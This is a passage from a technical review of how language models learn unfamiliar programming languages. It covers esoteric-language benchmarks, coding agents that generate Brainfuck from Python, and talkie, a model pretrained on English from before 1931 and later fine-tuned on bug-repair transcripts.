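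Chargeishvili also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,633 examples, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Without any documentation, the fine-tuned model solved 97.7% of the 664 calculations, and 83% of its programs for the 100 instructions ran. In an earlier version of the test, training on a quarter of the examples raised the share of programs that ran from 0% to 76%. Fine-tuning lowered the model's Python score on HumanEval by only 0.6 points.

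Some of this success was narrow. A copy trained only on fully specified calculations solved 96% of them, but just 29% of its programs for the open-ended instructions ran. The main model's training data came from a process similar to the one that produced the test answers, so the model may have learned some of the answers' arbitrary conventions. It solved six of the 41 tutorial exercises, which came from a separate book. GLM-5.2, with the guide, solved nine, but the difference is too small to be reliable.

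Developers also had to make most of the training data, since so little existed. Chargeishvili had DeepSeek-V4 Flash write about 10,000 candidate programs, ran them, and kept those that worked and passed an audit by another model. *Technical Report* (2025), from the bank Morgan Stanley and the company Prime Intellect, describes a similar process for Q, a terse language that traders use to analyse market data. A model translated Python solutions into Q, and the developers fine-tuned it on the translations that passed tests, then repeated the cycle. Progress eventually stalled until they pretrained the model further on a wider range of Q code. The best final model solved 59% of the test problems, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.

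Because their examples came from Python, the Q models also wrote Q in a Python style, using explicit loops where an experienced Q programmer would usually apply one operation to a whole list. The developers felt that the models answered everyday Q questions better before this fine-tuning than after. Tests that check only a program's output would not detect the difference.

TLA+ is further from ordinary programming than any of these. Engineers use it to describe how a system may behave over time, using sets and logic, so that a tool can check the design for errors. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) found that at most 26.6% of models' specifications had valid syntax and at most 8.6% were correct. It also reports that specialising in code made models such as DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama worse at TLA+. Those models are old, but the result fits Shneiderman and Mayer's view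 that a language with new concepts is much harder to learn than one with only new syntax. Python would be hard to learn for a model whose own language lacked variables, loops and functions, and easier for one whose language had them under other names.

### How fast a skilled programmer learns

These experiments measure how quickly a model that can already program learns another language, but not how much of that speed comes from its earlier training on code. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same Gleam or FORM training to a model that had never been trained on code, which none of these studies did.

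The imagined model would also be a skilled programmer, so these results are a reasonable first guide to how it would learn Python. But the models in these studies, like StarCoderBase when tested on Swift, already knew related languages, while the imagined model would know only its own. It would, however, have much more to learn from. The FORM and Q developers had to produce most of their examples themselves, whereas millions of Python projects are available to download, along with manuals, tutorials and answers to almost every common mistake.

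## Esoteric languages, with and without tools

Models do much better in esoteric languages when they can run code. On one set of short problems, the best models solved at most about a tenth in any esoteric language when they answered from a prompt alone. As coding agents, the strongest models solved most or nearly all of them, largely by writing Python programs that printed programs in the esoteric language. All the models had trained heavily on mainstream languages, so these results concern transfer from mainstream languages to obscure ones. But the agents' method suggests how a model fluent only in an invented language could produce working Python.

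### Answering from a prompt

EsoLang-Bench, by Sharma and Chopra, has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The easy problems include adding two integers and reversing a string. The harder ones include computing factorials, counting primes and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. To solve a problem, a program must pass all six of its tests. These problems are routine exercises in Python and JavaScript, and the top models solved all of them in those languages.

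The five esoteric languages have little in common with Python or with each other:

- Brainfuck has only eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells.
- Befunge-98 programs fill a two-dimensional grid. The interpreter moves across it in four directions, and some characters make it turn.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables. Programs do everything by applying functions to other functions.
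- Shakespeare programs look like plays. Each character holds a number, which the dialogue changes. A cat is worth 1 and each adjective doubles the value, so "a big big cat" is worth 4.

Sharma and Chopra used five kinds of prompt. The simplest contained the language's documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after the interpreter ran the tests. Two of these also used extra model calls to plan or criticise, but the extra calls did not help.

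For each language, the table shows the best score by any model with any prompt and the number of GitHub projects tagged with that language in May 2026. Python had at least 340 times as many tagged projects as any of these languages.

| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
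| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models solved only easy problems. With feedback from the interpreter, GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck.

One of the paper's examples shows why even an easy problem can be hard in Brainfuck. Asked to add two integers, a model first wrote this:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads one character, moves right, reads another, adds the second to the first and prints the result. But Brainfuck reads each character as its character code. If the input is "5 7", the program reads 53 for the digit 5 and 32 for the space after it, adds them, and prints the character with code 85, the letter U. A correct program has to recognise spaces and minus signs, turn the digits into numbers, add them, and turn the sum back into digits. Python's built-in functions handle most of these steps.

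GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but often gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of its programs failed before they started.

Some of these scores may belong to older models than the ones named. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Sharma and Chopra gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 exactly the same Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores as the May version gives their successors, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Three new models are unlikely to match their predecessors so closely. The general finding does not depend on these scores, however. In a separate run with eight attempts at each problem and no feedback, GPT-5.4 solved at most 8.8% of the problems in any of the five languages.

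### Solved examples and languages like Python

Including solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest change was in Befunge-98, where GPT-5.4 solved seven problems instead of two. Some of that gain could come from copying, because the three examples were solutions to problems in the test.

Models sometimes failed even to copy answers from their prompts. GPT-5.4 solved only two Brainfuck problems when its prompt contained answers to three, and no model solved anything in Whitespace. In one failed Whitespace answer, GPT-5.4 surrounded its program with ordinary text. Whitespace interpreters are supposed to ignore visible characters, but the one in this study rejected them. Stray spaces in the text would probably have broken the program anyway. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers can represent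 Whitespace programs correctly, and they attribute the zero scores to a lack of training data. But a model that can't reproduce a program from its own prompt is struggling with the answer format, so the zero scores are weak evidence about whether it could work out a solution.

Examples helped much more in an earlier study of different esoteric languages. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), Wang, Amjith and colleagues tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. They had a model write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. This raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% on one set of problems, and in Minipy from 51% to 65% on HumanEval. Models still did far worse in these languages than in common ones.

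Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to these languages' resemblance to Python. That is plausible for Minipy and Pyth, since an example is easier to learn from when most of it is already familiar. It would also fit the earlier finding that shared keywords and names were good predictors of transfer. But Wang and colleagues raised the scores by adding the examples, and did not vary the resemblance while keeping everything else the same. The added Pyth solutions also came from the same set of problems as the test, so copying may explain part of that gain.

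### Rare languages or hard ones

Low scores in these languages might have little to do with how rare the languages are. Brainfuck would be laborious to write even if it were common online, and most Python programmers would find it very hard.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not make top models fail like this. They point to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, new results in mathematics, and high scores in Rust, which has less public code than Python. They also cite a test of whether models can recognise a certain type of mathematical function. Accuracy on that test fell gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, whereas scores in the esoteric languages fell to zero on problems above the easy level.

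Most of this evidence doesn't address the objection, which is that the languages are hard rather than the problems. A model that can prove a difficult theorem in English may still lose track of its position in Brainfuck's row of cells. Rust is a better comparison, but it has variables, functions and text handling, so simple problems are much less laborious in it than in Brainfuck.

The numbers of tagged projects don't support rarity as the main explanation either. Models did best in Befunge-98, which had fewer projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra still group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as the better-resourced languages, and say that the typical failure changes from wrong output to invalid syntax as languages get rarer. A simpler explanation for Befunge-98's higher scores could be that it has built-in commands for reading and printing numbers.

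They also argue that the documentation was sufficient, because one of the researchers used it to write solutions to most of the problems. But the researcher could test each program with an interpreter as often as necessary, while the models had either no interpreter or only a few rounds of feedback. At least one of the published sample solutions is also doubtful, because it sets a Shakespeare character's value with the line "You are 72", which the instructions in the later agent study list as invalid.

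Sharma and Chopra accept that they have not proved rarity is the cause. They say this would require an artificial language that matches a familiar one in complexity, with researchers varying how much of it models trained on. PyLang, the invented language in the study by Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, comes closer to this. It had no public code, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% of the problems in it when the prompt included rules and examples. A lack of training code alone therefore does not push a strong model's score close to zero. Much of the collapse in the esoteric languages is probably due to an unusual way of computing, or to programs that are very long and easy to get wrong.

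### The same problems as a coding agent

Sharma and colleagues then gave the same problems to six coding agents, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in order, keeping its files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem. Its instructions included a short guide to the language and common pitfalls. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

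| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

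These results are quite stable. Across three separate sessions, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

The six agents differed much more in how well they could adapt to an unfamiliar language than in how well they could fix bugs in a familiar one. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects, all six scored between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5 was less than three points behind Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, but 76 points behind on average in the esoteric languages.

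Whitespace went from impossible to the easiest of the four languages. Apart from its invisible characters, it is much like a conventional assembly language, with instructions to add, read and print numbers and to jump to another part of the program. The strong agents began by writing a small program, 84 lines long in Opus 4.6's case, that translated readable instruction names into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. After that, they could ignore the invisible characters. This is further evidence that much of the difficulty had been in writing down the answers.

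### Writing programs that write Brainfuck

The instructions did not suggest metaprogramming, but the strongest agents often used it, especially in Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

The 24,500-byte Brainfuck program mentioned earlier was Opus 4.6's solution to the problem of adding two integers. The agent had solved the first three problems by directly writing programs of 102, 5 and 115 bytes. Its first program for adding integers was 1,884 bytes and failed. It then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck and used it to produce the 24,500-byte program, which passed all six tests.

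Some simplified Python shows how such a library works:

```
code = ""
pos = 0

def goto(cell):
    global code, pos
    code += ">" * (cell - pos) + "<" * (pos - cell)
    pos = cell

def add(source, target):
    global code
    goto(source)
    code += "[-"
    goto(target)
    code += "+"
    goto(source)
    code += "]"
```

The variable `pos` records which memory cell the Brainfuck program will be at, so `goto` can calculate how many arrows to print. Calling `add(0, 3)` prints `[->>>+<<<]`, a loop that subtracts 1 from cell 0 and adds 1 to cell 3 until cell 0 reaches 0. The agent no longer has to count arrows. It can also give cells names such as `carry` and `total`, and build larger operations from functions it has already tested.

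Opus 4.6 needed those larger operations because a Brainfuck cell holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255, but one of the tests adds 999 and 1, and others use negative numbers. The library therefore stored each decimal digit of a number in its own cell and the sign in another. To add two numbers, the generated program adds one pair of digits at a time and carries, as people do on paper. A short piece of Python can generate the thousands of Brainfuck commands this takes.

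Opus 4.6 may not have written the failed program by hand, as the paper says it did. In a transcript from a separate session with more lenient rules, it used a Python generator from the start of this problem. Its first generated program passed only two tests because it stored each number in a single cell. Opus 4.6 then rewrote the generator to use decimal digits instead of patching the Brainfuck, and the second program, again 24,500 bytes long, passed. In both accounts, Opus 4.6 solved the problem by changing the Python and generating the program again.

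The work also helped with later problems, because the agent could reuse the library. In the same transcript, Opus 4.6 needed the lowest common multiple of two numbers. It planned to divide one by their greatest common divisor and multiply by the other, using parts it had built for earlier problems. On another problem, it rejected a standard method that needed a substring search and chose one that needed only equality checks. It already knew the algorithms and could choose the ones that were easiest to build from its library.

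To find out how much metaprogramming mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned it for the two best agents. In Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. These results may overstate the effect of metaprogramming, because the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' command line, which the agents could also have used for other things, such as running many tests.

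Even so, the ban provides some of the best evidence on whether models struggle with these languages because they are rare or because they are hard. GPT-5.4 had the same knowledge of Brainfuck in both conditions, but it solved 50 more problems when it could use Python to keep track of the details. The main obstacle on those problems was the work of writing Brainfuck correctly.

The agents could also solve problems when they had to write their generators in languages other than Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79. Python, JavaScript and Rust are all mainstream languages that the agents already knew well, so these results are limited evidence about restricted training.

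### Advice and helper code

Sharma and colleagues tested whether weaker agents had failed only because they didn't think of metaprogramming. They gave three of these agents detailed written advice based on Opus 4.6's work. For Brainfuck, the advice was to "treat Python as a compiler", store numbers as decimal digits, and fix mistakes in the generator instead of in the Brainfuck. In another condition, the agents also received helper code from the strong agents' sessions. The table shows how many of the 80 problems they solved.

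| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the helper code, Sonnet 4.6 did as well in Brainfuck as Opus 4.6 had done alone. The researchers conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini had mainly lacked the ability to build the tools, not the idea of using them. The code contained no solved problems, but it could do arithmetic on decimal digits and print the results, which is much of the work in a problem like adding two integers.

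The explanation is less convincing for Befunge-98, where the helper code was a small simulator for checking programs and the agents could already run their programs in an interpreter. Perhaps the simulator's source code was useful mainly as precise documentation of the language's rules.

Letting agents run their code more times on each problem made little difference to those that were already failing. With more runs, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 hardly improved in either. Opus 4.6 also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used, so it didn't succeed just by writing more.

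An interpreter would therefore not be enough for a restricted model if the model could not use the results well. It also follows that an outsider could help a restricted model a great deal with a small amount of code.

### What changed between the two studies

The next table shows GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck under increasingly favourable conditions. The first two rows come from Sharma and Chopra, and the others from Sharma and colleagues.

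| Condition | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 5 |
| Coding agent without metaprogramming | 29 |
| Coding agent with metaprogramming | 79 |

Working as an agent helped even without metaprogramming. It let GPT-5.4 test its programs on its own inputs, revise them many more times and reuse parts of earlier solutions. Metaprogramming then added more than everything else combined. Because of the confusion over model names, the first two figures could be GPT-5.2's. In that case, part of the jump from 5 to 29 would come from using a newer model.

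Tools alone do not explain the difference between the studies, because Sharma and Chopra had already tested two coding agents in March. With an interpreter, the agents did about twice as well as models that only answered prompts. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2, had the best result, 13.8% in Brainfuck. Three months later, Codex running GPT-5.4 solved 98.8%.

The later study used newer models and also changed the rules. Its instructions emphasised that the agents had unlimited time and test runs, and forbade them to give up on a problem while they had submissions left. Its guide to Brainfuck warned that input arrives as characters, not numbers; overlooking this is the mistake in the short program above. Nobody ran the March agents under the June rules, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The new rules weren't enough by themselves, since GPT-5.4 mini, Haiku 4.5 and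 Kimi K2.5 each solved no more than five Brainfuck problems under them.

Both studies also predate the current generation of models. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a first update for 1 November 2026, to retest every model and add at least 40 new, private problems. GPT-5.4 had already solved all but one of the 320 agent problems, so the original problems can no longer be used to measure improvement in the strongest agents. A new test without tools would be more informative, because it could show whether newer models are better at writing esoteric languages directly or only at finding ways to avoid doing so.

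### Generating Python from an invented language

A model fluent only in an invented language could use metaprogramming in the opposite direction, writing programs in that language that print Python. This should be much easier than generating Brainfuck, because Python already has names, functions, lists and numbers of any size, whereas Opus 4.6 had to build decimal arithmetic out of Brainfuck's eight commands.

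Take the stack notation from the beginning, in which this program adds up the even numbers in a list:

```
0 [ dup 2 mod { + | drop } ]
```

A generator could print a fixed piece of Python for each symbol. With a little tidying, the result would be:

```
s = [0]
for n in numbers:
    s.append(n)
    s.append(s[-1])                  # dup
    s.append(s.pop() % 2)            # 2 mod
    if s.pop() == 0:                 # {
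        s.append(s.pop() + s.pop())  # +
    else:                            # |
        s.pop()                      # drop
```

Here `s` is a Python list that serves as the stack. For the list 3, 4, 10, it correctly ends up holding 14. No Python programmer would write the function like this, but it works. To produce it, the model would need the Python syntax for a loop, a condition and a few list operations, which it could look up in the first chapters of a manual and test with an interpreter. Once each piece worked, the model could turn many other programs in its own language into Python without learning much more. The program generating the Python would be a simple transpiler, and someone who already knew both languages could write it instead.

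The model would also need a way to run its own language. An agent can use Python to generate Brainfuck because most computers can run Python, but most computers would have no interpreter for a language that a developer invented for training. Without one, the model would have to write Python directly or translate step by step in its reasoning. The closest evidence on how well that would work is that the two best agents still solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems when metaprogramming was banned. Python should be far easier to write directly than Brainfuck, since its programs are shorter and its error messages are more informative.

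Generated Python would be most useful for self-contained programs and much less useful for fixing a bug in an existing project, where the model has to read other people's code and change a few lines. It also would not teach the model which library to use or how to call it. The model could look up functions one at a time, but only if it knew what to look for. The esoteric-language problems did not test either skill, because they are all short and need no libraries.

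The biggest uncertainty is whether a model trained only on an invented language would be as capable as the strong agents, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Besides writing Python, these agents could design a library, choose a representation for numbers and find the cause of a failed test, skills they had learned from training that included huge amounts of mainstream code. Haiku 4.5 could also write Python, but it failed even with helper code. A restricted model that had learned these skills in its own language could probably work around the difference in syntax quickly. A model that adapted only as well as Haiku 4.5 might benefit much less from the same tools.

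A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether metaprogramming depends on having a mainstream language available. Sharma and colleagues let agents write generators in Python, JavaScript or Rust. Researchers could instead allow only an invented language such as PyLang, after fine-tuning the model to write it fluently. If the agents still solved most of the Brainfuck problems, that would show that a mainstream language is not necessary. The models would still have learned to program from mainstream code, however, so the experiment could not show whether training on an invented language alone would produce the same skill.

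## A language model trained on text from before computers

The agents that used Python to write Brainfuck had all learned to program from huge amounts of mainstream code. By contrast, a model called talkie trained only on English from before 1931, and therefore on almost no code in any language. After fine-tuning on 100,000 records of software repairs, it fixed 4.5% of a set of real bugs in Python projects. An otherwise identical model trained on modern web text fixed 5.8%. Neither model had trained on much code before fine-tuning, and both did badly compared with models that had, so the small gap between them doesn't show that fine-tuning can easily make up for a lack of code in pretraining.

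These results concern transfer from English to a mainstream language, with no source programming language at all.

### English from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law published by the end of 1930. They chose this cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. Turing's paper on the machines now named after him came out in 1936, and the first electronic computers came later. But books published before the cutoff explain algebra, long division and ciphers, so talkie could learn something about following a procedure.

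For comparison, the researchers trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. FineWeb includes some code, for instance in tutorials and forum answers, but most of it is ordinary text.

Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as free of contamination by design, but some later text got through. Their classifier, which filtered documents by looking for words and phrases from after the cutoff, could miss a misdated modern book or an old book with a modern introduction. They acknowledge that talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A stray introduction is unlikely to contain Python, though, and talkie's programs give no sign that it learned much of the language. The leak matters more for the claim that talkie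 learned nothing about computers.

Scanning errors are probably a bigger problem for the comparison with the twin. All of talkie's text came from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Python depends on exact characters and indentation, so a model trained on garbled text might do worse at it, apart from any effect of the lack of code. The developers also caution in the talkie-lm code repository that the two training sets differ in subject matter as well as period.

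Talkie is also weak by current standards at tasks that involve no code. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other models on standard tests. On easy science questions, talkie scored 55.8%, GPT-2 XL 50.8% and Qwen3-4B 77.4%. GPT-2 XL is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Talkie and GPT-2 XL were one point apart on a test of choosing a sensible continuation of a passage. Some of the science questions may depend on discoveries made after 1930, but talkie's low coding scores are partly due to its weak general ability.

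### Writing Python from examples

Levine and colleagues first tested whether talkie could learn Python from a prompt. They used HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems, and included a few randomly chosen Python functions in each prompt as examples. The models had no manual and could not run code, but they had 100 attempts at each problem. The researchers tested several pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on web text. The largest pair took roughly a thousand times as much computation to train as the smallest.

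The vintage models did far worse than the web models, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt. The web models also scored low. The researchers' chart only goes up to about 25%, whereas Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, solved 70.2% of the same problems with 100 attempts at each.

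The most interesting success was with a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. If the letters have numbers from 0 to 25, the two calculations are:

```
encoded = (letter + 5) % 26
decoded = (letter - 5) % 26
```

Talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. That is possible, since a model could learn from old books that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition.

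But a model that mostly copies the prompt with occasional changes could also produce this answer. If it made the right change in 1% of its attempts, it would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Levine and colleagues do not report how often talkie made this change or how often it made other changes. A better test would use many pairs of functions whose inverses need different edits, and count how often the model's first attempt is right.

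The answer also depends on how Python handles remainders of negative numbers, which talkie had probably never encountered. To decode d, which is number 3, the program computes -2 % 26. Python correctly gives 24, the number for y, but C and JavaScript give -2, so the same edit would have failed in those languages.

This test shows how little Python a model pretrained on English can write from a few examples without further training, but not how quickly it would learn Python if it were trained further. The effective-data formula suggests that English pretraining helps a great deal once a model begins to train on Python.

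### Training on repair transcripts

The model card *talkie-1930-coder* describes how ricdomolm, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 transcripts of agents fixing software bugs. The bugs came from SWE-smith, a method for generating such exercises automatically.

*Training Data for Coding Assistants*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how John Yang and colleagues built SWE-smith from 128 Python projects:

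1. Start with a project that passes its tests.
2. Add a bug. A language model can rewrite a function so that it fails, or a simple program can delete a loop or swap two lines. Another way is to undo an earlier improvement to the project.
3. Run the tests, and keep the bug only if at least one of them now fails.
4. Have a coding agent try to fix it, and record every step.

Besides the corrected program, a transcript shows the agent reading a description of the problem, searching the files, running commands, editing the code and checking the result. Nearly all of this was new to talkie, including Python, the command line and the vocabulary of modern software.

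The developer trained talkie to predict only the agent's comments and commands in each transcript, with the files the agent opened included as context. The training took 2,016 steps on eight graphics processors. The card doesn't give the batch size (the amount of text in each step), so we can't calculate how many tokens the training used. The developer started from the original talkie, not the chat version, which Levine and colleagues had trained with help from Claude models. This avoided one way modern knowledge could have entered the model before the training on repair transcripts.

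The developer then tested the trained model on 446 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. ricdomolm reports the same training and test for the web twin in the companion card *talkie-web-coder*.

| Pretraining | Problems solved in each run, out of 446 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English from before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | 0.69 points |
| Modern web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | 1.04 points |

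The web model solved an average of 25.7 problems, and the vintage model solved 20. Much of that gap comes from one good run by the web model. It solved 23 problems in each of its other two runs, and the vintage model also solved 23 in two of its five. Because scores vary so much between runs, the true gap could plausibly be from zero to about three percentage points. Three points would be a large difference between models that score around 5%, so there are too few runs to show that the two models are equally good.

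### Two readings of a small gap

On the optimistic reading, talkie shows that fine-tuning can make up for a complete lack of code in pretraining. Before it was fine-tuned on the repair transcripts, talkie could write only one-line programs and small variations on its examples. Afterwards, it could navigate a real project and sometimes fix a bug. It fixed bugs about 78% as often as the twin. The training needed only the processors in a single machine. Developers who filter a subject out of pretraining usually hope that retraining will not easily restore it, but on this reading retraining would easily restore programming.

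The twin is the wrong comparison for that conclusion. It had trained on general web text, and its HumanEval results suggest that it had not learned to program well from the code in that text. The small gap therefore shows that web text gave little advantage over old text once both models had trained on the transcripts. To find out how much a lack of code in training hurts a model's coding ability, we need to compare talkie with a model that had trained on a lot of code.

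Several such models have been trained on similar transcripts. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, on only 5,000 of them, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem. Their model is two and a half times the size of talkie, was trained on more carefully chosen examples, and used a different agent program. It was also tested on all 500 problems in the benchmark.

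Smaller models help rule out some of those differences. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025), the developer behind the ricdomolm account, fine-tuned two small Qwen 3 models on 400,000 transcripts that also used SWE-smith bugs. These models used the same simple agent program as talkie. According to GitCode's page for another set of transcripts, *SWE-smith-mini_swe_agent_plus-trajectories-66k* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter model Klear-Agent-8B did nearly as well as Yang and colleagues' much larger one.

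| Model | Parameters | Pretraining | Repair transcripts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned talkie | 13 billion | English from before 1931 | 100,000 | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuned web twin | 13 billion | Modern web text | 100,000 | 5.8% |
| mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7 billion | Modern text and code | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| mini-coder-4b | 4 billion | Modern text and code | 400,000 | 26.8% |
| Klear-Agent-8B | 8 billion | Modern text and code | about 66,000 | 39.0% |
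| Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder | 32 billion | Modern text and code | 5,000 | 40.2% |

Size cannot explain talkie's low score, because a model with about an eighth as many parameters solved four times the share of problems. The number of transcripts cannot explain it either, since Klear-Agent-8B used fewer than talkie. Even if talkie had solved all 54 problems missing from its test, it would have scored only about 15% on the full 500.

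Olmedo also tested Qwen 3 4B Instruct, a code-trained model less than a third of talkie's size, without any of this fine-tuning. It solved 4.0%, about the same as talkie after fine-tuning on 100,000 transcripts.

Most of the difference between talkie and the Qwen models is evidently not due to the 1931 cutoff, because the web twin did almost as badly. Nor can all of it be attributed to code, because the Qwen models had also trained on many times more text of every kind, and their developers had already taught them to follow instructions and solve problems. They were also better general-purpose models, as the science questions show. A fair comparison would use a third version of talkie with the same architecture and 260 billion tokens of pretraining, a large share of them code. The table shows that 100,000 transcripts did not bring talkie close to a modern coding model, but it will be unclear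 how much of the remaining gap comes from talkie's lack of code until someone trains that third version.

It also isn't clear where talkie's score would have stopped improving, because each model card gives a result for only one amount of training. If the score was still rising quickly at 100,000 transcripts, the low figure would mean only that training ended early.

The fine-tuned talkie's score of 4.5% with one attempt could also make it a useful base for further training. Qwen 3 4B Instruct solved 4.0% of the problems with one attempt but 25.1% with a hundred, which would give reinforcement learning correct solutions to reward on about a quarter of them. Nobody has reported what the fine-tuned talkie solves with a hundred attempts, but its starting score is far higher than Qwen 3 4B's was in Fortran, where reinforcement learning still worked. The problems were different, though, and talkie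 might improve more slowly because Qwen could already program.

### Learning from transcripts alone

The transcripts could have taught talkie nearly everything it used, in which case its score is a poor measure of whether old English helps a model learn Python. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) provides some evidence on this by training models from random weights on only agent transcripts. The models made one pass through 1.76 million transcripts, or about 64 billion tokens. Most of the transcripts recorded coding agents at work, and the rest showed general tool use.

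Chai then tested the models on 91 of the easier SWE-bench Verified problems, each of which at least three small models had solved before. With a standard design, a model with 906 million parameters solved 25 of them. An improved design raised this to 34 at almost the same size, and even a model with 22.8 million parameters solved three. (These sizes exclude the parameters that encode vocabulary.)

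The percentages are not comparable with talkie's because Chai chose easier problems. But those 34 problems are 7% of the 484 in the benchmark that Chai could grade, so the model would have scored at least 7% on the larger set even if it had failed everything else. The fine-tuned talkie scored less than 7% with about fourteen times as many parameters.

Some of these problems require little programming knowledge. For example, the smallest model fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. When a user merged two datasets in a certain way, the result shared its table of attributes with the first dataset, so changing the attributes of one also changed the other's. The bug report suggested returning a copy of the table, so the model only had to find the right place in the code and make the edit, which took it 25 steps. Talkie's 20 or so successes per run may have included many problems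 of this kind, though the model card does not list which ones it solved.

Chai's models had about 18 times as many transcripts as talkie, so the experiment shows that transcripts alone can be enough, but not that talkie's 100,000 were. English pretraining may have let talkie reach its score with far fewer transcripts. The obvious control is to train a randomly initialized model with talkie's architecture on the same transcripts. A score near zero would mean that most of talkie's success depended on what it had learned from old books, while a score of about 4% would mean that the pretraining had added almost nothing.

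Either result would discourage a developer who wants to restrict a model, because an outsider with enough transcripts could teach the model some software repair whatever it had trained on before. But the SWE-smith transcripts exist only because other models, including Claude and GPT-4o, could already write Python and fix the bugs. If every capable model had the same restriction, none could produce such transcripts. People would have to start from ordinary Python projects, which are plentiful but rarely record how a programmer searched for a bug, tried a fix and found that it failed.

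### From no code to code in another notation

The imagined model would differ from talkie in ways that should mostly help it. It would know what a program is, have practised breaking a task into steps and finding its own mistakes, and understand the English used in bug reports. It would not know Python or its libraries and tools. Talkie had to learn all of this at once, so its score is a better guide to the least a restricted model might achieve after this training than to what the imagined model would achieve.

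Researchers could measure the difference by adding code to talkie. They could continue pretraining one copy on a large collection of programs in an invented language such as PyLang, with English explanations, and another copy on the same amount of ordinary text. They could then fine-tune both on increasing amounts of Python. If the second copy needed ten times as much Python as the first to reach a given score, training on the invented language would have reduced the Python needed by 90%. Most other models are unsuitable for this experiment because they have already trained on Python.

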